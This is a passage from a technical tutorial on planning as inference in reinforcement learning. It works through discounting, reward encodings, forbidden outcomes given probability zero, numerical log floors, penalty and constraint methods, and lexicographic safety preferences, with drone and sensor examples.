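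A constant can therefore reverse a ranking under exact inference, as it did for plans A and B in the previous section. Suppose the owner can service the sensor on the first day, which gives a reward of −1 that day and 0 on every later day. Skipping the service gives 0 on the first day and −0.5 on every later day. The task also offers a bonus of 1 elsewhere, so a designer who uses the exponential encoding subtracts 1 from every reward.

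| | Average return | Average return after subtracting 1 | Exact score | Exact score after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | −1 | −11 | −1 | −3.90 |
| Skip | −4.5 | −14.5 | −1.51 | −3.08 |

Both average returns fall by 10, and servicing still has the higher one. But skipping becomes better under the exact score, because the planner now predicts that the sensor will fail before the daily costs add up.

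Because of the 1 − γ term, the logarithm in the backup is also never below ln(1 − γ), so future losses can lower an action's score by at most −ln(1 − γ). This limit is 2.3 nats at γ = 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and the agent can accept a loss of 5 now to prevent a loss of 1,000 on the next step. Preventing the larger loss scores −5 and not preventing it scores −4.6, so the planner accepts a 99% chance of losing 1,000. With fixed dynamics, not preventing it scores −990.

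The limit is tighter for losses further away. If nothing else happens in the meantime, a loss k steps ahead can count for at most −ln(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.99, that is 2.3 nats for a loss 10 steps ahead and 0.46 nats for one 100 steps ahead. A planner with fixed dynamics would count the loss of 1,000 as 904 and 366, respectively.

The unit of reward matters here, as it does for other risk-seeking effects of the exact score. If we divide all rewards by 1,000, the loss becomes 1 and the payment 0.005. Not paying then scores −0.983, or −983 in the original units, so the agent pays. The designer has to choose a unit in which the worst losses are small compared with −ln(1 − γ), but this makes the inferred policy more random unless the inference is repeated.

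### When the agent brings about the ending

A planner should not change the probability of a battery failure. This restriction does not apply when the episode ends because the agent has reached its goal, since the agent's actions affect when that happens.

Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, give the agent a goal state but no reward function. The time at which the agent reaches the goal is unknown, so they infer it together with the policy. At each step, the planner chooses a probability q that the goal is still to come. Let A be the log-probability that the current action leads straight to the goal, and let B be the average value of carrying on. If the prior probability of carrying on is γ, the planner maximises

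(1 − q) × A + q × B − KL(q‖γ)

where the last term is the divergence between the two chances of continuing. The best choice is

q = γeᴮ / (γeᴮ + (1 − γ)eᴬ)

This q replaces the discount factor in the backup, so the discount depends on what lies ahead. With γ = 0.9 and B = −2, if the current action has a 1% chance of reaching the goal, q is 0.99 and the backup depends almost entirely on the future. If the action has an 80% chance, q falls to 0.60 and the immediate chance has much more weight.

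Substituting the best q into the objective gives ln(γeᴮ + (1 − γ)eᴬ). With A = 0, this is the logarithm in the exact-inference backup, except that B is an ordinary average over next states. The method therefore lies between the two backups. It lets the timing of success change, with a penalty, but keeps the environment's dynamics fixed.

If we hold q at γ instead of optimising it, the backup becomes

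Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × A + γE[V(s′)]

which has a constant discount. Rudner and colleagues prove that repeatedly updating the policy and q converges to the best combination in problems with finitely many actions, under a condition on the environment. They report that a neural-network version learned a range of simulated robot tasks significantly faster than the alternatives they tried, without hand-written rewards.

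### Impatience and multipliers above 1

Outside these constructions, a discount factor often expresses impatience, which is a matter of values, whereas a termination chance is a claim about the world that evidence can show to be wrong. If a better battery halves the sensor's nightly risk of failure to 5%, an owner whose γ accounted for that risk should raise it from 0.9 to 0.95. This raises the sensor's value from 10 to 20, so the owner should be willing to pay up to 10 for the battery. An owner who discounts only because early readings matter more has no reason to pay anything.

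Both can apply at once, and the factors then multiply, so an impatience factor of 0.95 and a survival chance of 0.95 give a discount of about 0.90. Someone who only watched the owner's choices with a single battery could not tell how much of the discount came from each.

Exact inference also treats them differently, because impatience is not an event and conditioning on success cannot change it. With impatience, the discount shrinks the rewards inside the exponential. The sensor that costs 1 a day then has an exact score of −10, equal to its discounted return, instead of the −2.90 that comes from a termination chance. The drawback is that λ shrinks at every step, as described earlier for discounted exponential utilities.

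The termination reading also assumes that nothing after the end matters, because the absorbing state has reward 0. This assumption suits a sensor that sends readings. It is harder to defend if the sensor leaks battery acid into a stream for years after it stops working, because the chance that the sensor has stopped is no reason to give the damage less weight.

Preference axioms allow some discounts that no termination chance can equal. Shakerinava and colleagues consider preferences over sequences of events and add an axiom called memorylessness. It says that an event e either leaves the ranking of everything that may follow it unchanged, or makes all futures equally good. When the ranking survives, the utility of "e, then a future" orders the futures exactly as the utility of the future alone does. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two such utilities can differ only by a constant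 and a positive factor. When utilities are single numbers, this gives

u(e, then the future) = r(e) + m(e) × u(the future)

The constant r(e) is the reward, and the multiplier m(e) acts as the discount. An event that makes all futures equally good, like a step into the absorbing state, has a multiplier of 0. All other multipliers must be positive, but the axioms do not require them to be below 1.

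A contest may have a round that doubles the points for every later round. That round's multiplier is 2, which cannot be the probability that the episode continues. The preferences are still coherent, and Bellman's equation still applies as long as the returns stay finite.

A constant discount between 0 and 1 needs a stronger axiom, which Shakerinava and colleagues adapt from earlier work. With γ = 0.9, the axiom concerns two lotteries over futures x and y. One gives "e, then x" with probability 1/1.9 and y with probability 0.9/1.9. The other gives "e, then y" with probability 1/1.9 and x with probability 0.9/1.9. Under the axiom, these lotteries are equally good for every event e. Putting the same event in front of both futures must therefore shrink the difference in their value to 0.9 of its size, a requirement someone can reject without being incoherent.

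If the contest has a known maximum number of rounds, we can restore the termination reading by dividing every multiplier by the largest one, M, and multiplying the reward at step t by Mᵗ. The multipliers then all lie between 0 and 1. Suppose there are three rounds worth 1 point each, and the first one doubles the rest, for a return of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. After the change, the rounds are worth 1, 2 and 4. The episode continues with certainty after the first round and with probability ½ after the second, so the average total is 1 + 2 + ½ × 4, which is again 5. The largest reward grows from 1 to 4 and would double with each additional round, so the method doesn't work if the contest has no last round.

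## Outcomes given probability zero

A designer may want to rule out an outcome altogether instead of giving it a large negative reward. In the exponential encoding and the preference distribution, a reward is the logarithm of a probability, so an obvious way to do this is to set the outcome's probability to zero. Its reward is then minus infinity, but this acts as a penalty that no benefit can outweigh only under some encodings and scores.

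Suppose a delivery drone has to get past a school. Plan A goes around it, which takes longer and gives a guaranteed reward of −1. Plan B flies straight over it and gives a reward of 0, but has a 5% risk of crashing in the playground, the forbidden outcome.

### The bottom of the linear scale

In the linear encoding, the worst outcome always has a success probability of 0, however mild it is. The courier's lost parcel had a success probability of 0 although its reward was only −1. The designer has to choose a finite reward for the crash, which determines how much the crash counts. With a reward of −10, plan A succeeds with probability 0.9 and plan B with probability 0.95, so plan B ranks higher. With a reward of −100, plan A succeeds with probability 0.99 and ranks higher. The order switches at −20, where a 5% risk of a crash lowers the expected reward by as much as the detour does.

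Lowering the crash's reward further gives more protection but moves the success probabilities of all other outcomes closer together, near 1. With a crash reward of −1,000,000, plan A's success probability is 0.999999 and an ordinary flight with reward 0 has 1. If a planner estimated these probabilities by simulation, plan A would fail about once in a million runs.

A zero has even less effect over several steps. The linear encoding evaluates one step chosen at random, so a ten-step plan with nine steps of probability 1 and one forbidden step of probability 0 succeeds with probability 0.9. It therefore ranks above a plan whose ten steps each have probability 0.8.

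### Forbidden outcomes without chance

When every action has only one possible result, the exponential encoding rules out forbidden outcomes. The probability that every step succeeds is the product of the steps' success probabilities, so one forbidden step makes it 0, whatever the other rewards are.

Suppose the drone has three routes with returns of −1, −2 and −3. Conditioning on success gives them probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If the first route crosses a no-fly zone and we set its success probability to 0, the probabilities of the other two rise to 73.1% and 26.9%. The second is still 2.7 times as probable as the third, so the ban does not change the relative probabilities of the permitted routes.

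In Levine's formula for this case, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(return) times an indicator that is 0 for trajectories the dynamics cannot produce. A forbidden trajectory therefore has probability 0, just like a physically impossible one. The ban also rules out states that lead only to forbidden outcomes. If every route out of a valley crosses a no-fly zone, the backward message for the valley is 0, so the planner never enters it.

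If all routes are forbidden, all the weights are 0, so dividing by their total is undefined. From this, the designer can at least see that the task is impossible as stated.

### Two scores that disagree about risk

With chance in the environment, the exact-inference score of plan B is

ln(0.95 × exp(0) + 0.05 × 0) = ln 0.95 = −0.05

Plan A scores −1, so the planner chooses plan B. The exact score ranks options by their average exp(return), where exp(return) is 0 for a crash, 0.37 for the detour and 1 for a clean direct flight. A crash again gets only the lowest value on a bounded scale, so plan B stays ahead until the risk of a crash exceeds 63%. If the drone passes the school 20 times, using plan B every time scores −1.03 and using plan A scores −20, although plan B has a 64% chance of at least one crash.

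Exact inference lets the planner change the odds in exchange for a penalty, and the penalty for removing a 5% risk entirely is only −ln 0.95, or 0.05 nats. If discounting acts as a chance of termination, the exact score also caps the penalty for a later crash. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a certain crash on the next step is only 4.6 nats.

The exact score ranks risks sensibly when all permitted outcomes have the same return. It then equals that return plus the logarithm of the probability of avoiding the forbidden outcome. For two equally fast routes with crash risks of 1% and 5%, the logarithms are about −0.01 and −0.05, so the safer route scores higher. The ranking can go wrong when the riskier option has a higher return.

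The fixed-dynamics score averages the rewards themselves, so plan B gets

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−∞) = −∞

and the planner chooses plan A. A policy that takes plan B only once in a thousand flights also scores −∞. The entropy bonus cannot help, since it is at most the logarithm of the number of actions. This is the infinitely weighted constraint that the designer wanted.

However, the score is −∞ whether the risk is one in a million or one in two, so the planner cannot prefer the smaller risk. It also cannot prefer the better of two plans with equal risks. Suppose a mechanical fault could cause a crash on any flight with a probability of one in a million, and the route adds no risk. The detour and the direct flight then both score −∞, although the direct flight is faster and just as safe. This violates the independence axiom, because mixing the same small risk into both options erases the preference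 between them.

In practice, most plans carry some risk. If wind gives the drone's position a normally distributed error, every flight has some probability of ending in the playground. By Bellman's equation, a state where every action is risky has a value of −∞, and so does any action with any chance of leading there. When all the actions in a state have this value, the formula for the policy divides 0 by 0.

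The fixed-dynamics score is normally a lower bound on the log-probability of success. For plan B, the log-probability is −0.05 and the bound is −∞. The bound is correct but gives no information about the log-probability.

### The infinite risk term in active inference

Active inference has no success event, so the designer puts the zero in the preference distribution p(o). Planners of this kind often minimise a quantity that Friston and colleagues call risk, which is the divergence between the outcomes q(o) that a plan is expected to produce and the preferred ones:

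risk = sum over o of q(o) × ln(q(o) / p(o))

For plan B, the crash contributes 0.05 × ln(0.05/0), which is infinite. Nuijten and colleagues construct their "risk-minimizing" objective by subtracting the entropy of the next state, given the previous state and action, from the cross-entropy. That entropy is finite for a finite list of states, so subtracting it does not remove the infinity. The risk-minimizing objective therefore has the same ties as the fixed-dynamics score.

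In active inference, a preference of probability zero also overrides the value of gathering information. Millidge and colleagues split the expected free energy, the quantity that the agent minimises, into two parts. Extrinsic value measures how well the expected observations match the preferences, and intrinsic value is the expected gain in information about hidden states. This gain is at most the logarithm of the number of hidden states. Suppose the drone can inspect a roof to find out which of eight equally suspect panels is broken, a gain of ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If the log-preference for a crash is 20 nats below that for a normal flight, a 1% risk of crashing lowers the extrinsic value by 0.2 nats, so the inspection is worthwhile. If the preferences give a crash probability zero, no amount of information can justify the inspection, even at a risk of one in a billion.

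Millidge and colleagues note that active inference usually defines preferences over observations. A probability of zero then forbids an observation, which may not forbid the event itself. If the designer assigns probability zero to a crash alarm, the drone can comply by switching the alarm off. Nuijten and colleagues also allow preferences over hidden states, which prevents this as long as the agent's beliefs about those states are accurate.

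### What software does with ln 0

Computers can store minus infinity, and the *log* function in the Array API, a common specification for numerical libraries in Python, returns it for an input of 0. Plan A never leads to a crash, so the crash contributes 0 × (−∞) to its average. Mathematicians set this product to 0 by convention, but standard computer arithmetic returns "not a number". Any sum that includes this value is also "not a number", so without some precaution even the safe plan has no score.

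The usual precaution is a floor, a tiny number used in place of zero. Salmon's *Module math*, the documentation of a genomics program unrelated to planning, describes a small constant that replaces zero so that a strict minus infinity doesn't spread "not a number" through the calculation.

Much of the research on active inference has relied on SPM, a MATLAB package for brain imaging. *pymdp* (2022), which introduces a Python library of the same name, explains that researchers had to adapt parts of SPM's main planning routine by hand for each new application. The library's code repository describes most of its low-level mathematical functions as ports of SPM's and includes MATLAB scripts for comparing the two. In those scripts, the logarithm function first adds 10⁻¹⁶ to its input.

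With a floor of 10⁻¹⁶, the forbidden outcome has a reward of ln(10⁻¹⁶) = −36.8 nats instead of minus infinity, and plan B scores 0.05 × (−36.8) = −1.84. The table shows plan B's score at several levels of risk, for comparison with plan A's score of −1.

| Risk in plan B | Exact-inference score | Fixed-dynamics score | Fixed-dynamics score with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | −0.000001 | −∞ | −0.00004 |
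| 1% | −0.01 | −∞ | −0.37 |
| 5% | −0.05 | −∞ | −1.84 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −∞ | −18.4 |

With the floor, the fixed-dynamics score again distinguishes small risks from large ones, but the ban is no longer absolute. Plan A ranks higher only if plan B's risk exceeds 1/36.8, or about 2.7%. If the planner minimises the risk term instead, plan B also gets credit for its uncertain outcome, and the threshold rises to about 3.1%. The floor makes almost no difference to the exact score.

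An agent that samples its actions from the inferred policy sometimes takes the plan with the lower score. When plan B has a 5% crash risk, the scores of −1 and −1.84 give it a probability of 30%. The drone would then fly over the school on 30% of its trips, with an overall crash risk of 1.5% per trip.

The threshold depends on the unit of reward as well as the floor. If the designer counts the detour as −10 instead of −1, the drone accepts any crash risk below 27%. Raising the floor to 10⁻⁸, or −18.4 nats, doubles the original threshold to 5.4%. Lowering the floor reduces the threshold, but numerical precision limits how far. The smallest positive number in standard double precision is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, which has a logarithm of −744. Even with that floor, plan B still ranks higher at a crash risk of one in a thousand.

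The same function can also weaken penalties that the designer chose deliberately. Suppose the designer supplies log-preferences of 0 for a clean direct flight, −1 for the detour, −50 for a crash on a road and −500 for a crash in the playground. If the software converts these to probabilities and then applies the logarithm with the floor, both crashes get a value of −36.8, and the planner treats them as equally bad although the designer put them 450 nats apart. Software that uses the log-preferences directly avoids this.

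### Forbidding an action instead of an outcome

The designer can also set an action's prior probability to zero. Levine shows that we can move a non-uniform prior into the reward by adding the logarithm of each action's prior probability, so an action with a prior of 0 has a reward of −∞. In active inference, Millidge and colleagues give each plan a probability that depends on its log-prior minus its expected free energy, so a prior of 0 rules out the plan.

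Giving a banned action probability zero causes none of the problems above, because the agent controls its own actions and can always comply as long as each state has at least one permitted action. If we ban flying over the school, the exact score and the fixed-dynamics score both give plan B a probability of 0. Neither score produces a tie at −∞, because the permitted actions keep finite rewards.

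However, the ban covers only the action it names, so it offers no protection if the detour has its own 2% risk of a crash. The designer must know which actions are dangerous in which states, which is often what the planner was supposed to work out. The ban also still applies if the school closes and flying over it becomes harmless, whereas giving the crash itself probability zero would then no longer exclude plan B.

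Inference cannot raise a prior probability of 0 either, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. This matters for methods that repeat the inference and use each round's policy as the next prior, like those of Rawlik and colleagues. If an error in the model gives a useful action probability 0 in one round, the action keeps probability 0 in every later round, even after someone corrects the model.

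### Penalties, thresholds and ending the episode

A floor is one way of setting a penalty. Subtracting λ from the reward when the forbidden outcome occurs is the same as giving that outcome a success probability of exp(−λ), so a floor of 10⁻¹⁶ corresponds to λ = 36.8. Choosing λ directly lets the designer see what it means. When λ is above 20, for example, Plan B's expected penalty of 0.05λ exceeds the reward lost by taking the detour.

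Another approach sets a limit on the risk and maximises reward within it. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the two approaches on a path-planning problem, where the cost is the length of the path and the risk is the part inside an unsafe region. In their example, the penalty method produces a shorter path that crosses the region. A limit of zero keeps the path outside it, and a higher limit can give either path. They also consider ranking plans by safety before anything else, which the next section discusses.

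Suppose the drone's risk of a crash must be at most 1% per trip. Plan B has a 5% risk, which breaks the limit, but a policy that takes plan B one time in five and plan A otherwise has a risk of exactly 1%. Its average reward is −0.8, which is better than plan A's −1. The best policy under a limit may therefore have to be random. If we ignore entropy, no penalty makes this policy the only best one. The planner always takes plan B if the penalty λ is below 20 and plan A if it is above 20. At exactly 20, all mixtures are equally good.

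The entropy term changes this, because the inferred policy is random anyway. The fixed-dynamics policy takes plan B one time in five if plan B's score is ln 4, or 1.39, below plan A's, which requires a λ of 47.7. A designer can adjust λ until the inferred policy meets the limit, but must readjust it whenever the risks or rewards change.

With a limit, the best action in a state can also depend on where the agent started. Suppose one drone passes the school on every trip and another on only one trip in five. Under the 1% limit, the first may fly over the school on one pass in five. The second may do so every time, since its overall risk is 0.2 × 5% = 1%. Both drones are in the same state beside the school, but their best policies differ. Shakerinava and colleagues contrast this with ordinary decision problems, where a single fixed policy is best from every starting state.

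They trace the difference to the axioms, since problems with limits violate both independence and continuity. The drone example shows how independence fails. Plan A is better than plan B because plan B breaks the limit. Mixing each plan with an 80% chance of staying safely in the depot reverses the order, because the mixture with plan B has a 1% risk, which the limit allows, and a higher average reward. No encoding that ranks lotteries by the average of a single number per outcome can reproduce this reversal.

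A third method needs no extra penalty term. It ends the episode when the agent violates the constraint, so the agent loses all later rewards. Preference axioms give this method some support. Shakerinava and colleagues assume an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. Using this assumption and their memorylessness axiom, they show that events equivalent to this outcome must be terminal, because nothing that happens afterwards can make a difference.

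The deterrent is only as large as the rewards the agent could lose. Suppose the drone makes up to 30 trips a day and earns 1 for each detour and 2 for each direct flight. A direct flight still has a 5% risk of a crash, which ends the day, though we assume the drone earns the 2 for that flight anyway. With at least 15 trips left, including the current one, the drone takes the detour because it has more than 20 points of later reward to lose. With 14 or fewer left, it flies over the school on every trip. The chance of a crash that day is 51%, all from the last 14 trips.

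The exponential encoding removes even this deterrent. Subtracting the maximum reward of 2 gives −1 for a detour and 0 for a direct flight. A crash no longer lowers the drone's total reward, because the drone could earn at most 0 on later trips and earns exactly 0 after the day has ended. It therefore flies over the school on all 30 trips, and the chance of a crash rises to 79%.

We can restore the deterrent by using two absorbing states, one for days that end normally and one for days that end in a crash. Shakerinava and colleagues make a similar split, with different utilities for safe and unsafe terminal states. If each step in the crash state has a reward of −2, the drone takes risks on the last 14 trips, as it did before the subtraction. Adding a penalty of λ at the moment of the crash prevents these risks too if λ is above 20. Without the −2 per step, the penalty would have to exceed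 49 for the drone to take the detour on every trip, because a crash on the first of 30 trips also avoids 29 later detours, each of which would lower the return by 1. If the crash state has a success probability of 0 instead, a planner with fixed dynamics also takes the detour on every trip. A planner that uses the exact score flies over the school on every trip, because each direct flight lowers its score by only 0.05 nats and each detour lowers it by 1.

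## Lexicographic preferences and what one probability cannot express

The fixed-dynamics score is the same for a small crash risk as for a large one if the penalty is infinite, and a large enough gain outweighs the crash risk if the penalty is finite. The owner of the delivery drone may instead always prefer the plan with the lower crash risk, however small the difference, and consider speed only when two plans are equally risky. This is called a lexicographic preference because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only if the first letters are the same. The preference is coherent, but no single number per outcome can represent it.

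### Utilities with several entries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern need the continuity axiom to reduce preferences to one number per outcome. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), they briefly considered lexicographic utility in 1947. Hausner proved in 1954 that if a ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, each outcome has a utility vector, a list of numbers. The utility of a lottery is the entry-by-entry average of its outcomes' vectors. We compare two lotteries by their first entries, then by their second entries if the first are equal, and so on.

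*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) gives an example from the economist John Chipman. An investor has several possible levels of wealth, one of which is negative and means ruin. The first entry of the investor's utility is 0 for ruin and 1 otherwise, and the second increases with wealth. The investor therefore minimises the probability of ruin and, among portfolios with the same probability of ruin, chooses the one with the highest expected wealth.

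Blume and colleagues also explain that n − 1 entries are always enough for n possible outcomes. The probabilities of a lottery must add up to 1, so n − 1 of them fix the lottery, and we can treat it as a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The first utility is a direction in this space, and a preferred lottery never lies lower along it. The lotteries that tie along that direction fill a space with fewer dimensions, where we look for a second direction, so the process stops after at most n − 1 rounds. The drone has three outcomes (detour, direct flight and crash), so it needs at most two entries.

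With infinitely many outcomes, the list may have to be infinitely long unless we add an axiom that keeps it finite. Shakerinava and colleagues state both Hausner's theorem and their own extension to sequences of events too strongly, with a finite list in every case. Suppose there is only one kind of event, and someone wants above all to maximise the probability that it never happens, then the probability that it happens exactly once, then exactly twice, and so on. This ranking satisfies their axioms, including memorylessness, but needs an infinite list. Their result about safety is unaffected because it needs only two entries.

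### An outcome that nothing can offset

Hausner's theorem does not tell a designer when to expect a second entry. Shakerinava and colleagues supply a simple condition, an axiom they call Safety First. It assumes an outcome o† so bad that, for all safe lotteries p and q and every probability ε above 0,

a lottery with probability ε of o† and probability 1 − ε of p is worse than q

For the drone, o† is a crash in the playground. Under the axiom, a direct flight with a one-in-a-billion crash risk is worse than the slowest safe detour.

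This breaks continuity. The direct flight is better than the detour, and the detour is better than a crash, so continuity requires some mixture of a direct flight and a crash to be exactly as good as the detour. But any mixture with a chance of a crash is worse than the detour, and the only mixture without one is the direct flight itself, which is better. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore assume continuity only for lotteries over safe outcomes.

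Safety First applies only when one lottery is risky and the other is safe, but independence extends it to pairs of risky lotteries. Suppose plan 1 has a 1% crash risk and plan 2 has a 5% crash risk. Both contain the same 1% chance of a crash, so independence lets us remove it and compare the remaining 99%. In that remainder, plan 1 is certain to be safe and plan 2 has a crash risk of 4/99, so plan 1 is better by Safety First. If the risks are equal, removing them leaves two safe lotteries, which we compare in the ordinary way.

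The resulting utility has two entries. A safe outcome gets (0, u′), where u′ is its ordinary utility, and a crash gets (−1, 0). Averaging gives a lottery with crash risk x the vector

(−x, (1 − x) × u′)

where u′ is now the average utility of the safe outcomes. Shakerinava and colleagues describe the second entry as the expected utility given safety. Strictly, it is that utility multiplied by the probability of safety, but the factor is the same for any two lotteries whose first entries are equal, so it does not affect the ranking.

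The 0 in the crash's second entry is arbitrary. We can add any multiple of the first entry to the second without changing any preference, because the second entry matters only when the first entries tie, and the added amounts are then equal. The crash's second entry could therefore be −1,000 or +1,000. Adding a multiple of the second entry to the first, however, can change preferences.

Suppose the drone has three routes on a windy day. The detour has no crash risk and a return of −1. The canal route has a crash risk of one in a million and a return of −0.5 if the drone doesn't crash. The direct route has a crash risk of one half and a return of 0.

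| Route | Crash risk | Two-entry utility | Fixed-dynamics score, crash at −∞ | Exact-inference score, crash at −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Canal | One in a million | (−0.000001, −0.5) | −∞ | −0.500001 |
| Direct | One half | (−0.5, 0) | −∞ | −0.69 |

The two-entry utility ranks the detour first, the canal second and the direct route last. The fixed-dynamics score also ranks the detour first, but if the detour is closed, it does not rank the canal above a coin toss over children's lives. The exact-inference score ranks the canal first, the direct route second and the detour last. If the canal route took slightly longer, giving it a return of −0.7, the exact-inference score would rank the direct route first.

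The tie in the fourth column shows that minus infinity is a worse model of the owner's preference than it seems. It violates both independence and continuity, while the two-entry utility violates only continuity.

### Planning with two entries

Shakerinava and colleagues then combine Safety First with memorylessness, the axiom that past events do not change the ranking of futures. An event that counts as the forbidden outcome gets (−1, 0), and a safe event that ends the episode gets (0, r), where r is its reward. For any other event e, followed by a future τ whose utility is (u₁, u₂), they obtain

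u(e, then τ) = (u₁, (1 + u₁) × r(e) + γ(e) × u₂)

Here 1 + u₁ is the probability that the future is safe, and γ(e) is a positive multiplier. Suppose a delivery earns the drone 2 points, the next flight has a 5% crash risk and earns 3 points if it is safe, and there is no discounting. The flight's utility is (−0.05, 2.85). With the delivery first, the utility is (−0.05, 0.95 × 2 + 2.85) = (−0.05, 4.75). The second component is 95% of the total 5 points, because the delivery's 2 points count only if the later flight is safe. This follows from treating all trajectories that contain a crash as equally bad.

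The first entry passes backwards unchanged because its multiplier is exactly 1. Under the axioms, a designer can discount the rewards but not the crash, so a crash risk a thousand steps ahead counts as much as one on the next step. With the discounted penalties of earlier sections, later risks count less.

We can find the best policy in stages. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) describes the general scheme, which is to find all policies that are optimal for the first objective, then choose those that are best for the second. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this works one state at a time. In each state, the planner keeps only the actions that achieve the highest possible probability of safety. This leaves an ordinary decision problem with one reward, which Bellman's method can solve.

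In a four-step example, the agent faces a 0.1 risk each time it leaves one of three dangerous states. In one of these states, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because going left is safer. In another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward.

The resulting policy takes one definite action in each state and is best from every starting state. The drone with 30 trips a day, for instance, takes the detour on every trip, however many trips are left. A limit on risk guarantees neither property because it violates independence, which lexicographic preferences satisfy.

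Their theorem assumes that every entry has a multiplier below 1, but the safety entry's multiplier is 1. For problems with finitely many states and actions, we can close this gap directly. Let h(s) be the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve from state s, with h = 1 after a crash. A policy that always picks a safest action keeps the average of h constant. Crashed states have h = 1, so the probability of a crash within n steps is at most this average, which equals h at the start. This holds for every n, so the policy achieves the minimum crash probability. If rewards are discounted, the rest of the proof is unchanged.

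Lexicographic preferences can also represent some constraints. Blume and colleagues point out that the lexicographic form covers any preference that depends on whether an outcome meets a condition, such as avoiding ruin or reaching a target level of wealth. A rule such as "at most a 1% risk" is different because it is a condition on the lottery, not on any outcome.

### When one large penalty is enough

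A planner with a single score can sometimes reproduce the lexicographic ranking. Suppose the score is the expected return minus λ times the crash risk. If any two options have crash risks that are either equal or at least δ apart, and expected returns that differ by at most R, then any λ above R/δ gives the lexicographic ranking.

The proof has two cases. If the risks differ, the penalty favors the safer option by at least λδ, which is more than R. The riskier option's return can be higher by at most R, so the safer option scores higher overall. If the risks are equal, the penalties cancel, and the option with the higher return scores higher.

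With δ = 0.001 and R = 10, the penalty must exceed 10,000. The exponential encoding turns this into a success probability of exp(−10,000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴³, which is too small for double precision. The computer stores 0, and options tie at minus infinity again. The largest penalty whose probability doesn't round to 0 is about 744 nats. With R = 10, that penalty can rank only options whose risks differ by more than about 1.3 percentage points.

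An agent that samples its actions needs a larger penalty. With a penalty just above R/δ, two options can have almost the same score, and the agent would then take the riskier one nearly half the time. To keep the odds of the riskier option below one in a thousand, its score has to be about 7 nats lower, which raises the penalty in the example from 10,000 to 17,000.

None of this helps the exact-inference score, which goes on trading risk against reward however large the penalty is.

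The condition on δ holds whenever the agent chooses from a finite list of options. A problem with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference between their risks. A large enough penalty therefore selects the right policy. That policy is still right when we also allow random policies, since their risks and returns are averages of those of the deterministic ones. Skalse and Abate (2024) note more generally, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, that for any policy that takes one fixed action per state, some ordinary reward function makes that policy optimal.

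However, the smallest difference, δ, can be tiny. If 30 coin tosses decide whether the drone crashes, the risks of two policies can differ by 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. With R = 10, the penalty would have to be about ten billion. The designer also has to know δ, which usually means calculating the risks of all the policies first.

### Why no penalty ranks every policy

Choosing the best policy requires less than ranking all of them. Randomized policies can differ in risk by arbitrarily small amounts, so no single penalty is large enough to rank every pair correctly.

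On a calm day, the safe detour has a return of −1, and the direct flight has a return of 0 and a 5% crash risk. A policy that flies direct with probability x has a crash risk of 0.05x and a return of −1 + x. With only these two routes, every λ above 20 ranks all the mixtures correctly, because the extra risk and the extra return over the detour are both proportional to x.

Now add a longer detour, also safe, with a return of −3. The owner prefers it to any policy with x above 0, since it carries no risk. For the score to agree, we need

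−3 > −1 + x − 0.05λx

which means that λ must exceed 20 + 40/x. If the agent flies direct once in a hundred trips, that is 4,020. If it flies direct once in a million trips, it is about 40 million. Whatever λ we choose, a small enough x makes the score prefer the slightly risky policy to the longer detour.

Skalse and Abate prove the general version in the same 2024 paper. A single reward for each state and action can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards also reproduces it. No weighted sum reproduces a lexicographic ranking whenever two of the rewards are neither constant across policies, nor equivalent, nor exactly opposed. In the example of the drone with two routes, the rewards are exactly opposed, so a single penalty was enough.

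This failure matters when a designer has to compare imperfect policies, but Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may suffice for a specific task in a known and fixed environment. A scalar utility is also enough wherever the first entry never varies. *VNM expected utility theory*, a forum post, suggests reading von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility as covering only the strongest preferences at stake in a given context. On that reading, a drone sorting parcels in a depot has an ordinary utility for speed, while a drone near a school has a utility for safety and is indifferent to speed.

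### Encodings that keep the priority

One way to keep planning as inference is to use two success events. The first is "no crash", and the second is "no crash, and success under a linear encoding of the return". If returns lie between −2 and 0, the three routes from the table have the following probabilities for these events.

| Route | P(first event) | P(second event) |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 1 | 0.5 |
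| Canal | 0.999999 | 0.75 |
| Direct | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A planner follows the two-entry utility exactly if it maximises the first probability and uses the second only to break ties. Conditioning on both events at once does not work, because the second event can occur only if the first does. Conditioning on both is therefore the same as conditioning on the second alone, which favours the canal.

Maximising also differs from conditioning. If the three routes are equally likely beforehand, conditioning on "no crash" gives the detour 40%, the canal 40% and the direct route 20%. Repeating this with each result as the next prior eventually leaves only the detour, but each round reduces the canal's probability relative to the detour's by only one part in a million, so it takes about 4.6 million rounds before the detour is 99 times as likely as the canal.

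Another possibility is a series of ever larger penalties λ. For each pair of options, the score orders them correctly once λ is large enough, so the ranking of every pair settles on the lexicographic one as λ grows. In the windy-day example, any λ above 500,000 puts all three routes in the right order. However, the scores of the canal and the direct route both fall towards minus infinity as λ grows. Giving the crash a success probability of 0 replaces each score by its limit before comparing them, so these two routes tie even though every λ above 500,000 ranks one above the other.

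We can keep that difference by extending the number system. Let ω be a number larger than every ordinary number. If a crash scores −ω, the detour scores −1, the canal −0.5 − ω/1,000,000 and the direct route −ω/2. The canal now scores higher than the direct route, because a millionth of ω is less than half of it. Blume and colleagues mention such a representation as an alternative to vectors. The corresponding preference distribution gives the crash a probability of exp(−ω), which is infinitesimal, meaning above 0 but below every ordinary positive number.

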